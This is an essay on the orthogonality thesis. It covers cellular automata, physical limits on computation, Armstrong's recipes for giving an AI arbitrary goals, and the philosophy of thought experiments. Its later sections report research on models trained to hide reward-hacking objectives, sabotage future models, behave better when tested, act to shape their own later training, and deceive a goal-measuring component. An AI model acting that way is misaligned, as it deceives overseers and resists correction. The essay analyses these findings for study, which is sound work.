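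Flint suspects that any pattern with such wide influence would have to perceive, think and act much like an AI. Several commenters disagreed. Ash is statistically the same everywhere, so one clearing procedure might work across the whole grid, and the designer could build it in from the start. That procedure would be an unintelligent script, like that of Armstrong's planner. So a small machine might take over its world and pursue one goal very effectively without the intelligence that the orthogonality thesis is about.

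Other toy worlds allow more control than Life. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, calls a cellular automaton *physically universal* if any change to the contents of any finite region is possible, given the right arrangement of cells around it. Schaeffer (2014) constructed one in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. Life isn't physically universal because it destroys information: many different states turn into an empty grid in a single step, before anything outside can respond to their differences.

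Even in Schaeffer's world, some goals are impossible. Janzing had already proved that in a physically universal world, no finite arrangement can keep a pattern in place for ever regardless of what lies further out. Because any change is possible there, some arrangement of the distant cells would replace the pattern with something else. No agent in such a world could make Orseau and Ring's heart permanently safe. Schaeffer also describes an automaton, devised by Norman Margolus, in which impenetrable walls are possible. A heart behind such a wall would be safe, but nobody could ever change what was inside, so that world is not physically universal.

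Physical universality also sets no limit on how large the arrangement may need to be. Schaeffer notes that making one cell depend arbitrarily on a region takes at least one bit for each of the region's possible states. For a region of 300 two-state cells, that is 2³⁰⁰ bits, the same impossibly large table that ruled out patternless goals. So a bounded agent can carry out only a tiny share of the changes possible in its world.

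### Limits on computing and control

Conservation laws rule out some outcomes in our universe. The total electric charge never changes, for example, so no agent could leave the universe with only negative charges in it. The speed of light rules out others. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light-years away, so a paperclip maximiser from Earth will never make paperclips there.

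Physics also limits the agent's computer. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a one-watt machine can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. An agent with a fixed memory has to erase some bits to make room for new observations. But Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything along the way, if it has enough memory for the intermediate results.

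Erasing bits takes negligible energy in ordinary tasks but an enormous amount in brute-force searches. Finding a file whose SHA-512 hash is 512 zeros takes about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts. If each attempt erased a single bit at room temperature, the search would use about 4 × 10¹³³ joules. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would provide only about 10⁷⁰ joules.

A reversible computer could avoid the energy loss from erasure, but its speed would still be limited. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The computer could store about 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre. Nobody is likely to build such a computer, because its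 temperature would be more than 500 million degrees.

These limits leave plenty of room for intelligent agents, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. They also apply equally to all goals, because erasing a bit releases the same heat whatever goal the agent is pursuing.

Another limit concerns how much an agent can achieve with what it knows. Hugo Touchette and Lloyd proved in 2000 that

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

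Here ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty about the state of a system, in bits. The left-hand side is the reduction an agent achieves if it observes the system before acting. ΔH(blind) is the most any agent could achieve with the same actions without observing, and I is the information, in bits, that the observation provides.

Suppose 100 coins lie on a table, each equally likely to show heads or tails. The agent wants them all to show heads, but it can only turn coins over. Turning one over without looking achieves nothing, since the coin is still equally likely to be either way up. Each coin it looks at gives it one bit, so after looking at 60 coins it can remove 60 bits of uncertainty, and the other 40 coins remain random. An agent with a device that forced every coin to show heads wouldn't need to look. But such a device erases 100 bits, so Landauer's minimum applies to it. (The same accounting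 explains why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules, can't produce free energy.)

How much information an agent needs therefore depends on how exact its goal is. A one-gram steel paperclip at room temperature has an entropy of about 5 × 10²² bits, mostly because its atoms are vibrating. To put every atom into one specified state, an agent would have to acquire about that much information or remove the uncertainty some other way, such as by cooling the metal. An agent that just wants a paperclip can ignore the vibrations, because a vast number of atomic states count as success. It needs to know little more than where the wire is and how it bends.

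### An agent in distant parts

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. In that time, a processor that performs a billion steps a second completes 67 million steps. An agent made of computers on opposite sides of the planet therefore can't consult all its parts before every decision, so each part has to act partly on its own.

A commenter on Armstrong's draft turns this into an objection. The parts need rules for working together, and some final goals might not allow efficient ones. With such a goal, the parts might even fight each other. The commenter thinks there are probably few good solutions, and that the one an AI found would resemble morality, the human solution to the same problem.

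Whether the parts have any reason to fight depends on how the goal refers to the agent. Suppose a thousand computers run copies of the same program. If each copy wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, they have no conflict of interest, because a paperclip counts equally whichever copy makes it. But they will compete for steel if each wants to make as many paperclips as possible *itself*. Copies that each maximise their own reward signal have the same problem. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect trouble with self-centred goals, but it doesn't favour moral goals over immoral ones, since copies can share the goal of enslaving humanity as easily as the goal of helping it.

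Copies with the same goal can still get in each other's way, because they see different things. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for two such agents, over a limited number of steps, takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. The difficulty also varies with the goal. Factories making as many paperclips as possible can mostly work independently, but factories making exactly a million between them must keep track of one another's output. Teams of people paid to make the paperclips would need to coordinate in the same way, so this is part of the difficulty of the goal.

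Any agent made of many parts may need something like honesty and reliability among them, as the commenter says. But companies, armies and criminal gangs all have rules requiring these, and use them for very different purposes. The rules also apply only to members, so a thousand computers that never lied to one another could still turn everyone else into paperclips.

An agent can also avoid most of the delay by being compact. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best, so they take at least a millisecond to cross a human brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. Parts faster than neurons would do more between messages, but the designer could put them closer together.

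The objection is strongest for an agent spread across several stars. A message from our solar system to the nearest star takes more than four years, and the parts might upgrade themselves many times before a reply arrived. If an upgrade can accidentally change an agent's goal, some parts could end up with different goals before the others detected the change. That would limit how far an agent could spread without dividing into several agents, but the limit would apply to almost any goal.

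The same commenter argues more generally that the thesis assumes a great many facts about engineering don't favour some goals over others, and that any fact nobody has considered could turn out to do so. This is a fair criticism of the strong form, which requires equally tractable goals to take equal resources. It has less force against Armstrong's version, which allows one goal to take more resources than another as long as some agent can still pursue each of them well.

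### Constructor theory

The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto have developed *constructor theory*, which states the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a factory. A task is possible if the laws of physics allow constructors to perform it with any accuracy and reliability short of perfection. Turning wire into paperclips is possible, while running a machine for ever without a source of energy is not. Schaeffer mentions constructor theory as a motivation for his toy universe, where every transformation of a finite region is possible.

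This gives physical realisability a clear test. Someone who thinks that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is physically impossible has to argue that some physical law forbids it, not just that nobody knows how to make one. The theory also separates whether a task is possible from whether anyone can find out how to do it. For example, a file whose SHA-512 hash is 512 zeros almost certainly exists, and a printer with that file in its memory could print it repeatedly. Printing such a file is then a possible task, even though no one may ever find the file.

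However, the test doesn't establish that any particular agent is possible, because there could be a law forbidding it that we don't know about. The rules of Life fit in one sentence and contain no reference to special patterns, yet nobody proved until 2022 that they allow a stable pattern that nothing can build. The laws of our universe could similarly have consequences for minds that nobody has noticed. Nobody has given a reason to think that these laws single out the paperclip goal, but we can't use constructor theory to prove that they don't.

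The definition also places no limit on the size of the constructor. A task counts as possible even if each improvement in accuracy requires a machine a thousand times larger, whereas a resource-bounded agent is limited to the machine it has. A constructor also needn't be an agent. A paperclip factory can keep making paperclips without wanting anything, so being able to make paperclips doesn't imply that a mind that values them is possible.

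### The cost of the planner's search

Suppose that physics allows the agent and that its program is only 400 bits long, the length of 50 typed characters. There are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, programs of that length. In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the whole universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Even if testing a program took only one operation, a computer made of the whole universe would have tested fewer than half of them by now.

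A real test would take far longer, because the planner has to simulate the machine running each program in every environment. At 10²⁰ operations per test, the universe could have tested 10¹⁰⁰ programs, enough to cover those of 332 bits. That is only 66 bits fewer than the 398 it could cover at one operation per test, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs. Useful programs are usually thousands or millions of bits long, so a faster computer wouldn't make the search feasible.

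Armstrong's planner is therefore physically impossible, even when the agent it would choose could run on a cheap laptop. His argument for existence already allows for that, but the amount of computation the search needs does affect his further claim about a human society that spends a million years on the design. Even at 10³⁰ operations a second, with one program tested per operation, that society could cover only programs of about 144 bits, or 18 typed characters. To succeed, it would have to understand the problem well enough to rule out nearly all the candidates without testing them.

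Searches like this do succeed. Salo and Törmä found their pattern that nothing can build by looking for tiles that, when repeated across the whole grid, form a pattern whose only predecessor is itself. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible tiles of six by six cells, and they couldn't finish searching them all. But using a SAT solver, a program that rules out many possibilities at once, they found at least 52 different tiles that worked, one of which gave them the pattern they needed.

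Evolution is a more impressive example. By one estimate, roughly 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had tested a different random program, they could have tried every program of only about 133 bits, yet the human genome contains about 6 billion bits. Evolution could reach such long designs because it built on earlier ones that already worked a little. This kind of search needs partial successes that lead to better ones. A machine that bends wire badly is a step towards one that makes good paperclips, but finding a file whose hash starts with 20 zeros doesn't help find one whose hash starts with 21.

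## What human designers can build

People who want an agent with a particular goal can start with a mind that already works and try to change its goal, rather than search through every program. Armstrong takes this approach when he turns from agents that could exist to agents that people could make. He assumes that people can build some human-level AI, one that does any task at least as well as an average person, and describes several ways to give such an AI a different goal. In 2013 nobody had an AI general enough to try them on. Researchers have since trained language models to have a wide variety of chosen preferences, but they have much less control over what else the training changes.

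### Armstrong's recipes

The easiest case is an AI that predicts the result of each action and scores it with a separate utility function. A designer can replace the function, and Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis would then be trivially true. But neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such component, so he looks for methods that work without one.

One way to build an agent with a given goal is to copy a person. If people could make a working digital copy of a brain, they could build an AI with any goal that at least one human has had. Armstrong's examples include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Designers could then make the copies' goals more extreme, for example by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could copy a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of distant strangers, and replace "saving lives"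 with "maximising the number of paperclips".

Humans are good evidence that human goals are compatible with human intelligence, but the evidence weakens as goals become less human. Nobody can yet copy a human brain this way, and the surgery on the charity worker would work only if "saving lives" were a single replaceable part. The worker's motives may depend on compassion, guilt and memories of particular people, which wouldn't transfer to bent wire. Rewarding the saint's copy might only make it better at looking saintly, because the reward depends on what the designer can see.

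Another design uses threats. A person held at gunpoint will work hard at whatever the gunman orders, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests putting both parties into one AI. One component, which can be quite simple, measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the other if there is too little. The other is a human-level AI that cares most about its own survival, or about something else that the first component controls. In a milder version, the first component acts as an employer and gives the second an internal reward. Armstrong expects that a human-like worker would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

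The threatened component in this recipe plays the same role as Yudkowsky's paid worker. It can notice how pointless paperclips are and still plan well, so Armstrong's combined system could be effective even if the strong form of the thesis failed in the way Yudkowsky describes.

By Armstrong's behavioural test, the combined system has the paperclip goal. But the thinking component has the goal of surviving, so it has a reason to deceive the measuring component. If a camera counts the paperclips, the thinking component could put a photograph of paperclips in front of it. Human employers have this problem too, and it gets worse as the gap in intelligence grows. The design therefore produces an agent that pursues whatever the measuring component can measure, and only for as long as the thinking component can't fool it.

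Armstrong also suggests changing an AI's code at random, then using evolution to restore any intelligence it lost. This would produce new goals, but designers couldn't choose them. Designers could also build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent, or combine two agents that negotiate a joint goal. Armstrong concludes that people could "nearly certainly" make a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand. That seems too confident. Copying covers goals that people have had, and threats cover goals that a simple device can measure. Wanting paperclips to exist in a galaxy from which no signal will ever return is easy to understand, but it probably belongs to neither group, so a designer would have to rely on the speculative surgery.

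Armstrong's main proposal for building a superintelligent agent with goal G is to attach an oracle to a human-level AI that has that goal. He infers that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build an oracle. This doesn't quite follow, because the human-level AI still has to think of the plans, so a critic could accept that people could build an oracle but deny that the combination is superintelligent.

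He also suggests that a committee of human-level AIs with goal G could check everything a superintelligence does, although he accepts that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee. Another of his suggestions is to promise an AI a large reward for working towards G for a day, switch it off before it receives the reward, and start again the next morning with a fresh copy. This works only if the AI doesn't realise what will happen, and a superintelligence that knew its designers' habits presumably would realise.

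### If only some routes lead to high intelligence

Bostrom warned that a chosen goal might not be easy to instil, but he expected simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi, to be easier to build in than human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal out. But designers who train an AI on human behaviour may find human-like motives easier to produce than the single goal of counting grains of sand.

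Wei Dai raised a related objection in a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). Yudkowsky had commented that, if the thesis were false, it would be mysteriously impossible to build a system that generates possible actions, predicts their results and selects among them by any criterion except one. Dai replied that this sounds less strange if we consider how people might reach superintelligence. Perhaps the only practical routes are evolution, or copying the smartest humans and letting them modify themselves. Both could severely restrict the resulting goals. General-purpose planners and oracles might remain worse than humans until a superintelligence existed to design them.

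Dai also asked who the defenders of the thesis were arguing against, if they meant only theoretical possibility. He doubted that any AI researcher thought a builder with unlimited computing power and intelligence couldn't create AIs with diverse goals.

His scenario would put large categories of goals out of human designers' reach, which Armstrong calls incompleteness. It wouldn't affect an unbounded planner, who needn't follow any of these routes. Part of the scenario now looks unlikely, because general-purpose language models are already useful for answering questions and making plans. But developers have built all these models in much the same way, by training a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly written by humans, and then adjusting it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports evidence that models resist the later adjustments and tend to revert to what they learned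 at the first stage. If so, some goals may be harder to reach from this starting point than from others.

### The expense of changing goals

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that changing the goal of an efficient intelligent agent is usually not an easy way to make another one. The post objects to orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished agent could switch between arbitrary goals, but not to orthogonality in design, which means that people could build an agent for any goal.

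An agent with a separate world model, planner and reward function can switch goals easily, but planning every action from scratch takes a lot of computation. Many systems trained by trial and error avoid this by learning directly which action to take in each situation. The actions they learn depend on the reward they had during training.

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with 100 squares. To reach one particular square, it can use a table that lists the best next move from each of the 100 squares. If the designer changes the destination, the robot needs a different table. Tables for all 100 destinations would have 10,000 entries in total, which is manageable. But if the goal could be to reach the nearest square in any chosen set, the robot would have to go back to planning, because there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, far too many for each to have its own table.

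Specialisation can also limit what an agent knows. A robot that earns rewards only for reaching squares may never learn what the boxes contain, so it could not follow an instruction to find the fragile ones. The post concludes that developers facing different constraints will balance efficiency and flexibility differently.

Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis was always about design. They are right, and specialisation may even help make a paperclip agent possible, because an agent that will only ever make paperclips can leave out everything else. But the argument counts against the easiest of Armstrong's recipes, in which a designer replaces the goal and keeps the rest. One reader suggested that large language models have a limited flexibility, in that they can pursue any goal a person would plausibly have, because their training text contains people pursuing such goals.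 This resembles Armstrong's recipe of copying human motives, but it doesn't require brain scans.

### Giving a language model a chosen preference

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried to give a model preferences it had no reason to have already. They wrote a five-rule "constitution", a document that describes how the model should behave. Three rules were familiar: avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on an evaluation. The other two were to favour America and to prefer six cheeses common there over six European ones.

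They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to predict invented documents that described the rules, and then to imitate answers that followed them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding answers that fitted the constitution. Afterwards it almost always chose a listed cheese over a European one and an American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did. Its scores for scientific knowledge and following instructions were close to the original's.

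This supports Armstrong's view that training can produce quite arbitrary preferences without much loss of ability. But choosing a cheese when someone asks is far less demanding than pursuing a goal over months, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would take any action to promote American cheese. Khursheed and colleagues also made three versions of the constitution, which gave different reasons for the rules. As a side effect, models trained on two of them took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model when tested as agents.

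An earlier experiment came closer to instilling a goal. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score language models during training. The model learned about these errors from invented documents, then practised exploiting some of them. It later exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators still identified it.

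Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and a third tries to make users emotionally attached to it. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models in all. They tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

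The training sometimes taught unintended behaviours too. In about 20 per cent of sampled test conversations, the model also invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a mistake in one set of training data, where on average 11 per cent of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the model's. After they corrected the data, the rate in the worst model fell from 66 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Three retrained models kept about 95 per cent of the original's ability to follow instructions, but they sometimes made up facts or wandered off the subject.

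The experiment also showed how hard it can be to find out what a model has learned. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models was allowed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each attempt, and it guessed correctly in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58 per cent. A designer who accidentally gave a model an unwanted goal might therefore fail to find it, even after looking.

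### When a narrow change spreads

Designers can also get a much broader change than they trained for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, it did so about a fifth of the time. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

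In these studies, another language model usually gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fits human values and one for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the common standard, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for values and, to exclude nonsense, above 50 for coherence.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and remain otherwise unchanged, but only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The broad change took a smaller adjustment to the network than the narrow one to fit the training examples equally well, and it was more stable when they disturbed the network slightly.

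Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easier way to keep the change narrow. They trained a model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of each adjustment rose and fell during training. No schedule produced a model that fitted the financial examples as well as the others did but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They tried only a few schedules with one model and one dataset, so other methods might still work.

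Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona because, in human writing, a person who deliberately gives harmful advice is often malicious in other ways. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the retrained model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted the order of the answers by maliciousness. Prompts that made the original model behave as an evil character showed no such pattern.

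Li and colleagues also rewrote requests for advice as requests for code, and the reverse, without changing the content. Training on the advice format made the models significantly more misaligned than training on the code format. Designers might therefore be able to predict how far a change will spread, and choose training data that limits it. But they are unlikely to have intended a goal whose spread depends on the format of the examples.

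Other studies suggest treating the measurements with caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and permanently, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned again, and then realign it again. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A single misalignment score is therefore weak evidence of which goal, if any, a model has acquired.

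### What survives further training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a goal from one stage has to persist through the next. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by rewarding their models for breaking the rules they had just learned. They rewarded answers to harmful requests only when the requests were written as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 steps of training. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's.

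Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so the rule itself doesn't seem to have caused the resistance. The new training had nothing to do with America, but it often weakened the preference for America too.

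In 92 per cent of the cases where the models gave a harmful answer, their written reasoning argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model after the same training was 34 per cent. A designer who read only the stated principles might think the goal had survived, when it no longer controlled what the model did.

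Some unwanted goals are hard to remove. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a future model. Later training suppressed the goal, but the sabotage returned in response to prompts designed to provoke it. The same training greatly reduced deceptive behaviour in other tests, from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's model o3. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did.

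Models may also begin to take their own training into account. The LessWrong forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* says there is evidence that models sometimes choose what to do partly for its effect on later versions of the model. In some cases they describe these later versions as their future selves. A model that did this could try to protect a goal from training meant to change it.

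Researchers disagree somewhat about how to make a chosen character last. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is, because "I am risk-averse" applies more widely than a rule for a particular situation. Khursheed and colleagues found that the reasons they gave for their rules made little difference under pressure. The two claims may be compatible, since describing a trait could help it spread to new situations without protecting it from later training that rewards the opposite.

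### Failed training and possible agents

Designers can therefore use present methods to change what a model chooses quite reliably, even giving it a preference as arbitrary as one for certain cheeses. They have much less control over how far the change spreads and how long it lasts. None of these experiments shows that a model has a *final* goal of its designers' choosing, which it would pursue for its own sake in circumstances they never tested. Even the model that exploited errors it had only read about may have done so for some further reason.

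This imprecision is a serious problem for anyone who has to build a safe AI, but it is weak evidence about which agents can exist. Training makes many small adjustments to one network, usually one that has already learned from human text. It reaches only a tiny proportion of the network's possible settings, and none of the programs with a different structure. For example, ordinary training kept producing a model that was malicious in general, but Soligo and colleagues changed the method and made the narrow medical model, which gave bad advice only about medicine.

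If a hundred laboratories tried to train a model to want only paperclips and all failed, they would have good reason to distrust their methods. If those methods differed greatly, the failures would also be some evidence of a deeper obstacle. But proving that no such agent could exist would require explaining why the obstacle would also stop designs that none of the laboratories could reach.

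## What the thought experiment can and cannot establish

Laboratories can test only a tiny share of possible agents. Armstrong imagines a planner that can try them all, but nobody will ever observe it doing so, and it isn't obvious how imagining it could teach us anything about the world.

Armstrong's story rebuts the argument that paperclip maximisers can't exist because no engineer could design one. To do this, it only has to describe how an agent could exist even though no engineer could have designed it. Proving that a paperclip maximiser *could* exist is harder, because every premise of the proof has to be true. Estimating how likely such an agent is, or how easy it would be to create, requires information about how agents actually come into being, which we can't get by imagining a planner that can pick any design.

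### Arguments in disguise

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in a picturesque form. He reasons that thinking alone can't produce new facts about the world, so a thought experiment can only rework what we already know. We should believe its conclusion only as far as the argument would justify it without the story. Norton adds that some of the argument's assumptions may be unstated.

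Thought experiments sometimes contradict each other, and Norton thinks any theory of them must explain how one of them goes wrong. The philosopher Archytas imagined standing at the edge of a finite universe and holding out a stick. Either the stick goes through or something beyond the edge stops it, so he concluded that there is no edge and the universe is infinite. Aristotle argued that the universe can't be infinite. He imagined an endless line turning in an infinite universe, starting parallel to another endless line and then crossing it. There is no first angle at which the lines cross, because at any angle where they cross, they have already crossed at a smaller one. Aristotle concluded that the lines could never cross, which is absurd because the turning line does cross the other.

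Norton thinks we resolve the conflict by writing out both arguments and looking for the bad step. Each argument seems to have one. Aristotle assumed that the crossing must have a first angle, but it needn't, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. Archytas assumed that a finite space must have an edge, but the surface of a ball is finite and has none.

In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, James Robert Brown thinks a few thought experiments do more than rework what we already know. His best example is Galileo's. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If so, a cannonball tied to a musket ball should fall faster than the cannonball alone, because the pair is heavier. But the musket ball should also slow the cannonball down, so the pair should fall more slowly. The contradiction disappears if everything falls at the same speed.

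Galileo needed no new observations for this, and Brown points out that the result isn't a truth of logic either, since bodies could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Brown concludes that we can sometimes perceive a law of nature with the mind's eye. But his remark about colour also supports Norton's view, because it shows that Galileo assumed that speed depends on a property like weight, which adds up when we join two bodies. Experience has to supply that assumption.

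Brown also offers an example from mathematics, which Christopher Freiling published in 1986. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. If it is true, the points on a line can be ordered so that each has too few points before it for a random dart to have any chance of hitting one of them. But if two darts are thrown independently, one of the points they hit must come before the other in this order, so something with zero probability happens at every pair of throws. Brown thinks this refutes the hypothesis, and that no formal argument could do so because the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it. Norton replies that the argument is an informal one from an analogy with real darts, and that the analogy doesn't support the conclusion. Brown admits that only a minority of mathematicians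 accept the refutation.

*Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, the logical form of a thought experiment never justifies it in any deep sense. That seems right about Armstrong's argument, whose premises are more doubtful than its logic.

Armstrong's argument gains little support if Brown is right. Brown accepts that intuitions can be mistaken, and he thinks only a few thought experiments let us perceive laws of nature. Galileo's thought experiment works because it shows that Aristotle's theory contradicts itself, but a planner could search every design and find nothing good without any contradiction.

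### Does the planner's success support the conclusion?

We can apply Norton's method of opposed thought experiments by giving the same super-agent the goal of making Eker's pattern appear in the Game of Life after the first step. It checks every design and reports that none works. Its abilities are the same in both stories, so if it succeeds with paperclips and fails here, the difference must come from the goals and the worlds. Armstrong's story, written out as an argument, needs the premise that some bounded design is effective at G, which is already the conclusion.

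A sceptic could also imagine an unlimited *critic* that examines every possible agent and finds none that is any good at G. Readers will find the planner's success or the critic's finding easier to picture depending on whether they already believe in paperclip maximisers, so neither story gives them a reason to change their minds.

Armstrong doesn't need to produce a design, since mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding it. For example, a host who divides guests into two groups by tossing a coin for each one separates half of the feuding pairs on average. The best division can't be worse than the average, so some division separates at least half, though the proof doesn't identify it. The trouble with Armstrong's argument is that the planner's intelligence sets no such minimum for the best agent.

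A defender could get a minimum from an agent that already exists. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that the claim worth defending is that if an agent with some goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. People have many goals, so this version starts from known cases. The defender would still have to show that an agent can gain intelligence without losing its goal, but that is a narrower question than whether a planner would succeed.

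### What we can imagine

Many people find the orthogonality thesis plausible because they can picture a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post about Bostrom's later book on the subject, says the thesis is initially appealing because it seems logically consistent and we seem able to imagine such a machine.

Picturing the machine may not show that it is even logically possible. David Hume wrote that nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible, but people can seem to imagine impossible things. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, anyone could picture a computer printing a counterexample and mathematicians checking it. The picture was easy to form because it left out the numbers, even though no counterexample was possible.

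People who don't know any chemistry can imagine discovering that water isn't H₂O. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke argued that because water is H₂O, they are imagining some other liquid that looks like water. Similarly, someone who pictures a brilliant paperclip maximiser may be picturing a machine that only seems brilliant.

David Chalmers distinguishes what seems conceivable at first sight from what would still seem conceivable after ideal reasoning, and argues that only the latter is a good guide to what is possible. Even if he is right, people can't do ideal reasoning about a machine with billions of parts. An unbounded planner could, but our imagining that it would find no problem doesn't show that it would find none. Norton is harsher about philosophers' imaginary cases, saying in *The Worst Thought Experiment* that stories about zombies, which behave exactly like conscious people but aren't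 conscious, lead readers to accept "hokum" that would never otherwise survive scrutiny.

Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, object that imagining a clever paperclip maximiser is misleading. We can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which they reject. We would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, because its ability to reason about everything else would lead it there. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, these realists argue, a superintelligence would discover those too and stop making paperclips.

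This is a good objection to relying on the thought experiment, since a writer can call a machine brilliant without showing that its abilities are compatible. But the objection doesn't establish that the maximiser is impossible. The comparison with evolution concerns a belief, so the critic also has to claim that discovering a moral fact would change what the machine wants. Scott Aaronson, who has doubts about the thesis, takes a reasonable middle position. He accepts that an AI might master moral philosophy and never use it to question its paperclip goal, but denies that this is trivially true.

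### Replacing the picture with a model

Yudkowsky points to the formulas for agents with unlimited resources, which anyone can inspect to see that they work the same way for every goal. This defence doesn't depend on what anyone can picture. If such a formula counts as a mind, these agents are counterexamples to the claim that *all possible minds* must come to value life. Yudkowsky adds that redefining "intelligent" to exclude them changes nothing important, because an agent that could surround a star with solar collectors would be just as powerful without the label.

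For very small worlds, a real computer can replace the formula. A laptop can plan backwards through a fully observed world with 1,000 states, and the amount of work is the same whatever rewards the states carry. This proves that a bounded agent can have a wide range of goals in a world of that size. It doesn't prove much about superintelligence, because the method is useless in a world with 2³⁰⁰ states.

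Reasoning from unlimited agents to limited ones is risky, and Norton gives an example of how such reasoning can fail. A helicopter rotor that pushes a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v produces a lift of mv. If we double its radius and halve its speed of rotation, it moves twice the mass of air at half the speed, so the lift is still mv. However many times we repeat this, the lift stays the same, but an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn would produce no lift. The infinite case can therefore differ from every finite one, so the fact that an unlimited agent can have any goal is weak evidence about limited agents.

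### The seven claims

After introducing the super-agent, Armstrong lists what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe. There has to be some goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too.
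4. A human society with great resources that was highly motivated to achieve G itself couldn't do so.
5. The same goes for any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to follow G.
7. No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

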